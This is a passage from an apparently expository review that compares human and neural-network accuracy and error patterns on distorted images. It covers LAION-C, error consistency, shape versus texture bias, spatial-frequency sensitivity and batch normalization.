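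The networks' advantage on the other three distortions is far too large to be a sampling error, and people viewed each picture for long enough that brief exposure can't explain it. EVA-G, a very large transformer, had the highest overall score, at 67.5%. The average person scored 47.0%, and ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. ResNet-50 was also well below the average person on every distortion, so people still outperform the generation of networks they outperformed in 2018.

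A high score on images partly covered by stickers or geometric shapes may not mean that the network recognised the object. At the strongest settings, the stickers or shapes cover more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that some networks use the visible background. For example, a network could correctly answer "boat" because of some water between the stickers.

EVA's training may also have prepared it for these two distortions. It used masked image modelling, in which a program hides parts of each picture and the network learns to fill them in. The researchers suggest that this might make a network more robust to covered objects. If so, a distortion that is rare on the web can still resemble something in a network's training. Mintun and colleagues found the same problem with data augmentation on ImageNet-C.

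Like very low contrast, the luminance checkerboard may favour networks because people have to see faint detail, in this case within squares that are nearly black or nearly white.

The number of training pictures does not predict performance on LAION-C well. EVA-G trained on about 30 million pictures, although it also benefited indirectly from web data, because its training used the features of a CLIP network as targets. A large transformer trained on two billion pictures from LAION scored 57.3%. A much smaller transformer, trained on an extended version of ImageNet, scored 47.1%, the same as the average person. Another transformer of similar size scored only 36.4% after training on LAION, but it divided pictures into coarser patches, which may have hurt its accuracy.

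The scores also suggest that robustness on ImageNet-C does not come only from exposure to its corruptions. Li and colleagues ranked 40 networks on both benchmarks and found a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.66, which means that in about 83% of pairs, the network with the higher score on ImageNet-C also had the higher score on LAION-C. Familiarity with ImageNet-C's corruptions alone would not have given networks this advantage on new ones. Part of the agreement may reflect better recognition of objects in general, distorted or not.

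### Fine-tuning on the new distortions

The large transformer trained on two billion LAION pictures became much more accurate on LAION-C's six distortions after the researchers fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 pictures with those distortions. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched pictures, and from 88.2% to 97.8% on the luminance checkerboard. Average accuracy also rose on shapes and stickers, but the paper gives conflicting figures for those two. On clean pictures, accuracy barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.2%.

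The gains were largest at high strengths. On the strongest vertical lines, fine-tuning raised the network's score from 19.4% to 90.0%. These pictures evidently still contain enough information to identify most of the objects, though people and ordinary networks can't use it. The specialised networks of 2018 had shown the same for older distortions. Li and colleagues think the fine-tuned network probably relies on features that people do not use.

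The experiment doesn't show whether training on one artificial distortion helps with another, because all six were in the training set. Fine-tuning a network on five of them and testing it on the sixth would show this. Comparing it with a network fine-tuned on all six would show how much of the gain depends on training on the exact distortion.

### Results from 2026

Recent networks still have higher average accuracy than people on the model-vs-human benchmark. Wolff and colleagues list 80% for ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion parameters, and 78% for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, compared with 72% for people. Neither reaches the 82.9% that Noisy Student scored in 2021, so the largest networks have not steadily improved accuracy on these tests.

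A network can be more accurate than people on average and still do worse on some distortions. Xu and colleagues compared people with convolutional networks, vision transformers and networks trained on pictures paired with text. The networks were typically more accurate than people on clean or slightly distorted pictures, but people often still did better on strongly blurred ones. People's accuracy also varied less across types of distortion than the networks' did.

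LAION-C is still very hard for a network trained only on ImageNet. A vision transformer trained this way scored 49.8% on ImageNet-C at the highest distortion strength but only 16.2% on LAION-C at the middle strength (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026, *Back to Source*). These scores are not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' results, which are averages over all five strengths for 16 categories.

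Yang and colleagues then let the network adapt during the test, using the distorted pictures but not their labels. Their method adjusts a few extra inputs to the network so that the features of distorted pictures have nearly the same average and spread as those of ordinary pictures. This raised accuracy to 60.6% on ImageNet-C and 26.3% on LAION-C.

A method that helps with familiar corruptions can hurt with new ones. Tent, an older method that adapts a network by making its answers more confident, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 49.8% to 58.1% but lowered it on LAION-C from 16.2% to 0.8%. When most of a network's answers are wrong, making them more confident can reinforce its mistakes. Yang and colleagues tuned each method on one set of pictures and kept the same settings for the rest, so Tent might have done better with other settings. But even with the best method they compared, the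 network misclassified nearly three-quarters of the LAION-C pictures.

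## Which errors people and networks make on distorted images

Two observers with the same accuracy can make very different errors. When pictures are heavily distorted, ordinary networks give most of them the same one or two answers, while people keep using all the categories. Training a network on one type of distortion prevents this for that type. Recent networks are about as accurate as people, but they still tend to misclassify different pictures than people do.

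### Collapse onto one category

In the 2017 noise experiment, Geirhos and colleagues used the same number of pictures from each of 16 categories, so an unbiased observer would give each answer about 6% of the time. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92.3% of the pictures and GoogLeNet for 85.7%, while VGG16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. People were wrong more than half the time at this width but still spread their answers over the categories.

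Response entropy measures this spread. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that go to category *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where the sum runs over the 16 categories. An observer who uses every category equally often has an entropy of 4 bits, and one who always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0. AlexNet's 92.3% for "bottle" limits its entropy to about 0.7 bits, even if it divided its other answers evenly. The limit for VGG16 is about 2.4 bits. At widths of 0.6 and above, AlexNet and GoogLeNet answered "bottle" nearly every time.

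High entropy means only that an observer has no strong preference for particular answers. It isn't a sign of skill, since random guessing also produces nearly 4 bits. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues calculated each participant's entropy before averaging, because one person's preference for "dog" and another's for "cat" could cancel out in pooled answers.

A network's most frequent answer also depended on the distortion. ResNet-152 chose "bottle" for almost all pictures with strong uniform noise, but "dog" or "bird" for pictures with phase noise. The networks' most frequent answers did not simply match the category frequencies in ImageNet, so the networks were not consistently choosing the most common training category, which might be a sensible guess when the object can't be seen.

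The networks also did not always become less confident as the images became more distorted. Geirhos and colleagues calculated the entropy of the softmax values over all 1,000 ImageNet categories, which is low when a network assigns most of the probability to a few categories. Entropy generally rose with distortion strength, but for uniform noise and eidolons it fell again at some of the higher strengths. A program that accepted only high-confidence answers would therefore accept some of the networks' worst answers.

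### Softer probabilities and distorted training pictures

Raising the softmax temperature and drawing answers at random also spreads a network's answers more evenly, but it makes correct answers less likely. If the softmax values for cat, dog and bear are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A network that had correctly favoured "cat" would now give that answer only about half the time.

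This explains why ResNet-50's accuracy fell below 10% at a noise width of 0.1 when Geirhos and colleagues matched the spread of its answers to people's. People's answers were spread evenly across the categories because the objects were, and people recognised most of them. Changing the temperature also affects all categories alike, so it can't correct a preference for one of them. Lowering the score for "bottle" would be more direct, but the correction would have to change with the distortion.

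Networks trained on distorted images did much better. Those trained on eight conditions had an entropy close to 4 bits, as the specialised networks did, so the collapse is not built into the ResNet-50 design. However, this result covers only distortions the networks had trained on, so it doesn't show whether the training would prevent a collapse on new ones.

### Which categories they confuse

A confusion matrix gives more detail than entropy because it lists, for each true category, the share of pictures that received each answer. On clean colour photographs, people mostly confused animals such as bears, cats and dogs, while the networks often confused cars with trucks.

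To compare two observers, Geirhos and colleagues subtracted one confusion matrix from the other and tested which differences were too large to be chance. In the 2017 experiment, for example, people named 93 of 120 cats correctly (77.5%), while VGG16 named 96.8% correctly. The test gives the probability of a difference at least that large if people's true rate were also 96.8%. Each comparison involves 272 such tests, one for each combination of 16 categories and 17 possible responses, including no answer. They therefore required much stronger evidence for each difference than they would have for a single test.

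The comparison used noise widths at which people and networks had nearly the same accuracy, so a difference in the number of errors couldn't explain a difference in the kind of errors. At about 80% accuracy, their confusion matrices were similar. At about 46% and 17%, the matrices differed greatly, because the networks already favoured a few categories. The low-contrast experiment gave a similar result.

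To compare errors on distorted dog pictures, Dodge and Karam removed the correct answers from the confusion matrices and correlated the remaining entries for people with those for each network. In general, they found no significant correlation. They warned that the values might be unreliable at low distortion, where people made few errors.

The small number of pictures is also a problem at high distortion. Ten breeds allow 90 different confusions, and a network that classifies 100 pictures can make at most 100 errors, so most confusions would occur once or not at all. Even two networks with the same tendencies might then show only a modest correlation. The result is consistent with people and networks making different errors, but it's weak evidence on its own.

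In their laboratory study with easier categories, Dodge and Karam found that a network trained on clean pictures tended to give the same answer for different pictures when distortion was high. A network fine-tuned on distorted pictures had a confusion matrix more like people's. This agrees with the entropy results from 2018, although each category had only about ten test pictures per distortion type.

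### Failing on the same pictures

Two observers can have identical confusion matrices and still fail on different pictures. If each mistakes ten cats for dogs, they may be different cats. Error consistency compares the observers picture by picture. It is Cohen's kappa, applied to whether each answer was right or wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each has an accuracy of 80%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so we would expect them to agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Out of 100 pictures, both miss the same 12 instead of the expected 4.

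In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for two equally accurate observers as the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement. Copying half the responses and answering independently on the rest gives 84% agreement (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 68%), as in the example. κ depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so calling a cat a dog and calling it a bottle count as the same error.

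Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 benchmark measured error consistency between each network and each person at every distortion strength and averaged the results. On the twelve tests where the best networks were more accurate than people, networks were far less consistent with people than people were with one another, and more accurate networks were no more consistent with people than less accurate ones. On the five tests where people were more accurate (blur, sketches, edge pictures, silhouettes and conflict pictures), a network's accuracy predicted its consistency with people almost perfectly. CLIP made the most human-like errors on these five tests, followed closely by the SWSL networks.

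Most networks made errors that were much more like one another's than like people's. On the five tests that change a picture's style, error consistency between ResNet-50 and VGG16 ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. Between ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.68, although the two designs have little in common. Consistency was lower, from 0.09 to 0.67, between ResNet-50 and a copy trained on stylised pictures. The training pictures therefore seem to affect which errors a network makes more than its design does, though the difference was small on silhouettes (0.71 for VGG16 and 0.67 for the copy).

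### How accuracy limits error consistency

Unequal accuracy limits how high error consistency (κ) can be. Suppose a person is right on 60% of pictures and a network on 40%. On at least 20% of pictures, one must be right and the other wrong, which limits κ to 0.62. The limit rises to 1 if the network's accuracy is also 60%, then falls to 0.29 at 90%. If one observer is always right and the other isn't, κ is 0.

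This could account for part of the 2021 pattern. On the five tests where people were more accurate than the networks, a more accurate network was usually closer to people's accuracy, so its ceiling was higher. On the other twelve, further gains could make a network more accurate than people and lower its ceiling. CLIP may also have benefited, because its average accuracy was close to people's, while Noisy Student was far more accurate than people and had poor error consistency. Klein and colleagues point out that people's accuracies are closer to one another than to the networks', which is already a reason to expect higher consistency among people.

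One recommendation is to make the test hard enough that people are right about half the time, because κ then equals the share of responses the network copies from them, even if its accuracy differs from theirs. The difference in accuracy still limits that share. A network that is right 90% of the time can copy at most a fifth of the responses of someone who is right half the time.

### How certain the rankings are

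Klein and colleagues also calculated how much error consistency would vary by chance. They repeatedly drew random sets of pictures from the original test, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, recalculated κ for each set, and found the range that contained 95% of the results. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, this range was about 0.2 wide even with 400 pictures. The gap between people and networks in 2021 was roughly the same size, and the noise test had only 160 pictures per width.

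Averaging over many distortions and strengths reduces the uncertainty. When Klein and colleagues resampled the whole 2021 calculation, people were still clearly more consistent with one another than networks were with people, but each network's range overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. CLIP ranked first, and the order was broadly stable. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the original ranking and the resampled ones was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs of networks kept their order.

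The same problem affects Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour. Part of its score uses the 2021 data. A version of CLIP also came first in error consistency there, but any of the other networks in the top ten could have been second. Small improvements in error consistency are therefore poor evidence that a new network sees more like a person. Klein and colleagues suggest testing each observer on at least 1,000 pictures, with an accuracy of around 75%. Their resampling measures chance variation, so it doesn't remove the effect of unequal accuracy.

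### One-way confusions

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, reanalyzed the Tübingen confusion matrices to study errors that are more common in one direction than the other. If an observer labels 10% of cat images as dogs but only 4% of dog images as cats, that pair has a difference of 0.06. The 16 categories form 120 pairs. Breadth is the share of pairs with any difference, and strength is the average size of the difference in those pairs.

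If a network's answers collapse into one category, so that it always answers "bottle", only the 15 pairs that include "bottle" have a difference, and its breadth is 15/120 = 0.125. But each of those differences is as large as possible, so its strength is 1. The table gives the averages for the 2018 data.

| Observer | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| All networks | 0.535 | 0.141 |
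| Specialised networks | 0.503 | 0.030 |
| Multi-distortion networks | 0.583 | 0.025 |

People had small differences in many pairs, while the networks as a whole had larger differences in fewer pairs. The networks' errors favoured about five categories on average, compared with six for people. The category that received the most errors changed more between distortions for the networks than for people.

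The specialised and multi-distortion networks had few differences, and those were small. They did not differ significantly from people on Caglar and colleagues' single combined measure of asymmetry, even though their breadth and strength did not match people's. They were also more accurate than people, which alone could explain some of the low values, because an observer who makes few errors never makes most of the possible confusions. Apart from colour changes, specialised networks in the 2018 experiment beat people only on distortions they had trained on, so these figures are probably a poor guide to unfamiliar distortions.

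Breadth also depends heavily on the number of answers, because a single extra error counts as a difference. Individual participants had lower breadth than the pooled group, which Caglar and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of answers. In the 2021 data, where they pooled the distortion levels, people's breadth was 0.923. The results for strength are more reliable. In the 2018 data, each participant's average strength was between 0.024 and 0.043, while the ordinary pretrained networks and a broader group of distortion-trained ones ranged from 0.121 to 0.154.

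Caglar and colleagues link the human pattern to a graded sense of how similar objects are. That's plausible, but random guessing would also produce small differences in many pairs. Breadth and strength show that people don't share the networks' strong preferences. Showing that people's errors follow the resemblance between objects would also require looking at which categories they confuse.

### Rate–distortion curves

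The other 2026 analysis, *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* by Caglar, Mediano and Lin, tries to estimate how an observer trades information against errors. It uses rate–distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to find how much information a communication channel must carry to keep the average penalty for errors below a given level. "Distortion" here means this penalty, not damage to a picture. The paper treats a person or network as a channel from the true category to the answer. The rate is the amount of information the answers carry about the categories, which is 4 bits for an observer who is always right and 0 for one who guesses.

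The method first infers a cost for every confusion. It assumes that an observer gives answer *j* to a picture of category *i* with a probability proportional to

*p*(*j*) × exp(−λ × cost(*i*, *j*)),

where *p*(*j*) is how common that answer is overall and λ sets how strongly the costs matter. Suppose a cat picture has costs of 0 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 2 for "bear", and the three answers are equally common. The model answers "cat" a third of the time at λ = 0, 67% at λ = 1 and 87% at λ = 2. A program searches for costs that reproduce the observer's actual confusions. It then varies λ and calculates the rate and the average cost at each value, which gives a curve.

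Three numbers summarise the curve. The slope is its typical steepness, or how much more information the observer needs to reduce the cost of errors. Curvature is the variance of the steepness along the curve, and Caglar and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign of abrupt rather than gradual failure. The area under the curve is meant to measure overall efficiency.

Ordinary pretrained networks had steeper slopes and higher curvature than people, even where their accuracy was similar. The specialised and multi-distortion networks were more accurate than people and had about the same slope but lower curvature. The paper's discussion describes their curvature as elevated, which contradicts its results. If low curvature means gradual failure, these networks fail more gradually than people, which is not necessarily worse. Vision transformers did not differ significantly from people in curvature.

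### How much depends on the model

Each curve is an estimate based on a confusion matrix and the assumption that the observer makes the best possible use of limited information. Different sets of error penalties can fit the same matrix about equally well, so the result depends partly on the program's prior assumptions about which penalties are likely.

To check the method, Caglar and colleagues simulated observers with known costs. After they removed runs in which the calculation broke down, 31% of the remaining 1,662 still failed a fairly lenient test of whether the inferred costs resembled the true ones. The method recovered costs less well when errors were concentrated in a few categories, which is the pattern they report for networks. The range of λ can also matter. When they narrowed it, one apparent link between asymmetry and slope in the specialised networks shrank from −0.79 to about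 −0.13 and was no longer statistically significant.

Comparisons with the networks' internal responses offer limited support. Caglar and colleagues expected pairs of categories with a high inferred cost to produce very different responses inside a network. The correlation was positive in all 15 networks, but its median was only about 0.08 in the layer before the output. After adjusting for accuracy, they found a correlation of 0.41 between the area under the curve and the average difference between categories in that layer, but almost no correlation for slope or curvature.

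Accuracy also explains most of the connection between one-way confusions and the curves. *Same Compression Principle* cites the concentration of errors as a predictor of area and curvature beyond accuracy. But in the paper on one-way confusions, Caglar and colleagues found that the links between overall asymmetry and the three curve measures largely disappeared once they accounted for accuracy. Their evidence for a separate effect comes mainly from simulations in which, at matched accuracy, many weak asymmetries increased the area and a few strong ones reduced it. These results are predictions of their model and don't establish that the same mechanism explains the difference between people and networks.

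## Explanations for the difference

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why people cope better than ordinary ImageNet networks with unfamiliar distortions. Networks may rely too much on texture, or on too wide a range of spatial frequencies. A distortion may shift a network's internal values away from those it had in training. People may have visual mechanisms that networks lack, or they may have had more practice with poor-quality images. Each explanation fits some of the results but not all of them.

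### Reliance on texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, proposed that people are robust to distortion because they recognize objects by shape, while networks rely on texture. A network can often identify an object from a small patch of its surface, such as fur or a row of keys. If it relies mainly on such patches, noise and blur will greatly reduce its accuracy, because they change every patch but leave the overall shape visible.

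To test whether people and neural networks prefer shape or texture, researchers made 1,280 pictures in which the two conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the texture of another. All four networks in the study could classify the original objects and textures. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG16 17.2%. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture. Ten other people who were asked to choose the texture still often chose the shape.

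This preference alone doesn't show that relying on texture causes poor robustness. The researchers therefore repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct category among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10.0% of stylised ones, even after training on them. ResNet-50, which can use the whole picture, reached 79.0% on the stylised pictures, and after this training it chose the shape in 81% of conflict answers.

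The stylised network had never trained on noise, low contrast or eidolons, yet it did better than the ordinary one on nearly all the distortions from the 2018 study and came close to people's accuracy. The exception was blur, and Geirhos and colleagues suggested that the paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

Results on ImageNet-C were less favourable. The table gives errors as a percentage of AlexNet's error, so lower is better.

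| Corruption | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Stylised pictures only | Stylised and ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 69.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 79.8 | 71.2 | 66.2 |
| Defocus blur | 74.7 | 88.8 | 69.6 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 90.9 | 80.5 |
| Fog | 66.1 | 66.0 | 64.7 |
| Reduced contrast | 71.4 | 63.6 | 66.4 |
| Brightness | 56.6 | 79.0 | 57.8 |
| JPEG compression | 76.8 | 89.3 | 69.7 |

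Training on stylised pictures alone gave no overall benefit, partly because the resulting network was also worse on clean ImageNet pictures (60.2% correct, compared with 76.1%). Training on both stylised and ordinary pictures reduced the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions. Further training on ordinary pictures then raised the average error from 69.3 to 73.8, undoing more than half of the improvement.

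### Whether a preference for shape causes the robustness

If preferring shape makes a network robust, other ways of producing that preference should work too. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* using edge maps, which are line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet categories. Every network except the ordinary one trained first on altered pictures and then on a mixture of altered and ordinary ones. All the networks scored about 87% on clean pictures. The researchers then counted shape and texture answers on 100 conflict pictures.

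| Altered pictures in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary one but was slightly less robust. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between shape answers and robustness is about −0.14, so there is no sign that networks that give more shape answers are more robust.

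All four networks trained on stylised pictures were more robust than the two that were not. Repainting photographs in the style of other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as using paintings. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylised pictures help because they are strong data augmentation, and that the preference for shape is a by-product. They found the same with 200 categories and with larger networks. This agrees with the later finding that training with a wide variety of image changes, as in AugMix, carries over best to dissimilar corruptions.

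Their results are stronger evidence against the idea that shape helps robustness than against the idea that texture hurts it. In the same table, the rank correlation between texture answers and robustness is about −0.54, so networks that gave fewer texture answers tended to be more robust. But six networks are too few to establish this trend, and the best of them still gave 13 texture answers.

### Texture or local shape

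Conflict pictures may also be a poor measure of which cues a network needs, because an observer might follow texture when it disagrees with shape and still depend on shape for ordinary pictures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They also noted that the borrowed textures include colours and bits of contour, that these textures cover the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on icons that show an object's outline, which may have nudged them toward shape.

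Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into 9 or 36 squares and shuffled them. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that each observer kept.

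| Observer | 9 shuffled pieces | 36 shuffled pieces | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, transformer version | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling an image's 36 pieces breaks up parts such as an ear or a wheel, and it did by far the most damage to the basic ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence.

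The comparison with people is less clear-cut. Smoothing reduced people's accuracy by 2.1% and the basic ResNet-50's by 20.5%, so the network still depended far more on texture than people did. But shuffling was also a stronger alteration than smoothing. By the researchers' image measurements, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left about 18% of the shape. The shuffled pictures may have been harder simply because shuffling removed more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture.

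Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture by a fixed set of image measurements that doesn't depend on the networks, and divided the spread between categories by the spread within them. If *J* is this ratio, the damage from an alteration is

1 − *J*(altered pictures) / *J*(clean pictures).

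If the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks in the study lost more accuracy from Gaussian blur, which represented loss of texture, than from bending the picture on a grid, which represented loss of shape. Jiang and colleagues concluded that these networks do depend more on texture than on shape.

However, they had also replaced the bilateral filter with blur and shuffling with bending. At the one pair of settings they compared without matching the damage, four of the five networks already lost more from blur. The new alterations may therefore explain the reversal just as well as the matching does. Blur also removes texture less selectively. Burgert and colleagues found that it left only 66% of the shape, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter. The two studies don't settle whether local shape or texture matters more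 to a network, because the answer seems to change with the alteration.

The texture explanation predicts that a new distortion will do little harm to a network's accuracy if it leaves small patches intact. Cutting an image into 36 pieces and shuffling them preserves nearly all the texture, yet ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy on such images. Rotation also preserves texture, but people did much better than networks on rotated pictures in 2018.

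### The frequency content of a distortion

Networks can use detail that people hardly see. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures from which they had removed all but the highest spatial frequencies. The remaining detail was almost invisible, but the networks classified more than 50% of the pictures correctly. A network that has learned to use such detail will be vulnerable to any distortion that disrupts that detail.

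They measured this vulnerability on CIFAR-10 by adding one grating at a time to the test pictures, always at the same strength. A network with ordinary training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. A network trained on Gaussian noise was much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the very lowest. When the researchers added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

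Noise training should therefore help most against distortions whose energy is mainly at high frequencies. To test this, Yin and colleagues calculated how much of the energy in each distortion lay at high frequencies:

‖*H*(distorted − original)‖² / ‖distorted − original‖²,

where *H* keeps only the high frequencies. The larger this share was, the more noise training tended to help. They also tried a more direct way of making a network depend on low frequencies, which was to put a fixed low-pass filter in front of it. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for some of the distortions.

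| Distortion | Ordinary training | Training on Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 60.0% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 89.3% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 84.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% |

The filter and the noise training helped with the same distortions and hurt with the same ones. This is good evidence that frequency matters, because the filter changes only the frequencies that reach the network.

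Frequency content is less useful for explaining how networks generalize to low-frequency distortions such as fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. The network did worse on fog than an ordinary network, even though its training noise matched fog's frequency content. Its accuracy was 90.9% on the weakest fog and 46.3% on the strongest, compared with 96.1% and 74.3% for the ordinary network. Yin and colleagues suggested that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies contain most of the energy in photographs.

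Another possible reason is that two distortions can have equal energy at each frequency and still look different. Fog is a smooth, bright haze, while fog noise is random. The failure to generalize between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise also supports this explanation, since the two have almost the same power and the same spread of frequencies.

### A wider band than people use

Networks may also be sensitive to more frequencies than people are. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 people and 76 networks on greyscale pictures from 16-class-ImageNet at 20% contrast, with noise in one band of frequencies at a time. Each of the seven bands was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest.

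For each frequency band, the researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. If weak noise is enough to do this, the observer must depend heavily on that band. They then fitted a bell curve to the results and measured its width at half its height. The width was 1.0 octave for people, about the same as earlier studies had found for recognising letters and detecting gratings. For the networks, it ranged from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to 6.0 for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. The highest frequency within this width was therefore twice the lowest for people, but about 5 to 60 times the lowest for networks.

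This would explain why noise that covers all frequencies harms networks so much. Such noise disturbs people only within their narrow band, while a network is sensitive to much more of it. This also fits Jang and colleagues' finding that people's advantage was larger for pixelated noise than for cloudy noise, because pixelated noise has more of its power at high frequencies.

Networks with a wider band generally had a weaker preference for shape. Width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape preference between networks, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%. These are correlations, so they can't show that narrowing a network's band would make it prefer shape. The evidence about adversarial training is firmer, because Subramanian and colleagues compared copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in how much of it they had received. More adversarial training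 made the band wider, which may partly explain why adversarially trained networks did worse on random distortions in the 2021 benchmark.

The widths are rough estimates. The study used only four noise strengths, and the seven bands spanned about seven octaves, so a width of 6.0 covers nearly the whole tested range. People took part online and could look at each picture for as long as they liked.

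Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, experimentally changed which frequencies a network is sensitive to by adding a term to the training objective, and found that this improved accuracy on robustness tests. They also found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on its training images, training method and architecture, so a wide band need not be a fixed property of neural networks.

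A single narrow frequency band cannot explain how well people recognise blurred pictures. The human band typically centres on 28 to 56 cycles per picture. A blur of 7 pixels, as in the 2018 study, removes more than 99% of the amplitude at 20 cycles and above, leaving almost nothing in that band. People still named about half the objects, so they must be able to use lower frequencies when the usual ones are missing. Subramanian and colleagues note that filtering a picture and adding noise to it are known to give different results in people.

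### Mismatched internal statistics

Many convolutional networks include batch normalization, which keeps the values inside the network within a stable range. It converts each value to

(value − mean) / standard deviation,

then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of pictures. During a test, the network uses averages stored from training, and these describe ordinary photographs.

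Distortion can make the stored averages wrong. Suppose a feature has a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and noise raises the mean to 5 and the standard deviation to 3. A value of 5 is now typical, but the network converts it to (5 − 2)/1 = 3, as if the feature were unusually strong. With the new mean and standard deviation, the result would be 0. Such errors could build up over many layers and push very different pictures toward the same answer, which might be one reason networks assign so many distorted images to categories such as "bottle".

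If mismatched averages are the main problem, correcting them with unlabeled distorted pictures should let a network recover without changes to its other weights. Yang and colleagues' 2026 method provides an indirect test. It gives the features of distorted pictures nearly the same average and spread as those of ordinary ones, and it raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points on both ImageNet-C and LAION-C. Mismatched averages therefore seem to account for some of the loss, but most of the errors on LAION-C remained.

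Mummadi and colleagues instead took a network trained on ordinary photographs, kept its convolutional weights fixed, and tuned only its learned scales and shifts on the distortion used in the test. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% on Gaussian blur, from 61.3% to 82.7% on speckle noise, from 66.6% to 81.0% on frost and from 78.5% to 87.0% on pixelation. The network must already have had features that survive these distortions, but weighted them too lightly. Similar tuning on stylised pictures raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400, so the network had also learned something about shape. However, the network was tuned and tested on the same distortion, so the experiment doesn't show that it could handle a new one.

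The same experiment also shows a limit of the batch-normalization explanation. These ResNet-18 networks used group normalization, which calculates the mean and standard deviation separately for each picture, so they had no stored averages that could be wrong for distorted pictures. The ordinary network still scored only 43.0% on blur. Vision transformers also normalize each picture separately, and they also lose accuracy on distorted pictures.

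The two noises with equal power are a further problem, at least for the first layer. That layer computes weighted sums of pixel values. If noise has an average of zero and affects each pixel independently, the variance it adds to such a sum is

(variance of the noise) × (sum of the squared weights),

whatever the shape of the noise distribution. Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise of equal power therefore have nearly the same effect on the first layer's averages. Mismatches could still arise further on, because the non-linear steps respond differently to a few extreme values than to many moderate ones. Geirhos and colleagues published no measurements of the later layers, so it's unclear how large those mismatches were.

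### Contrast gain control

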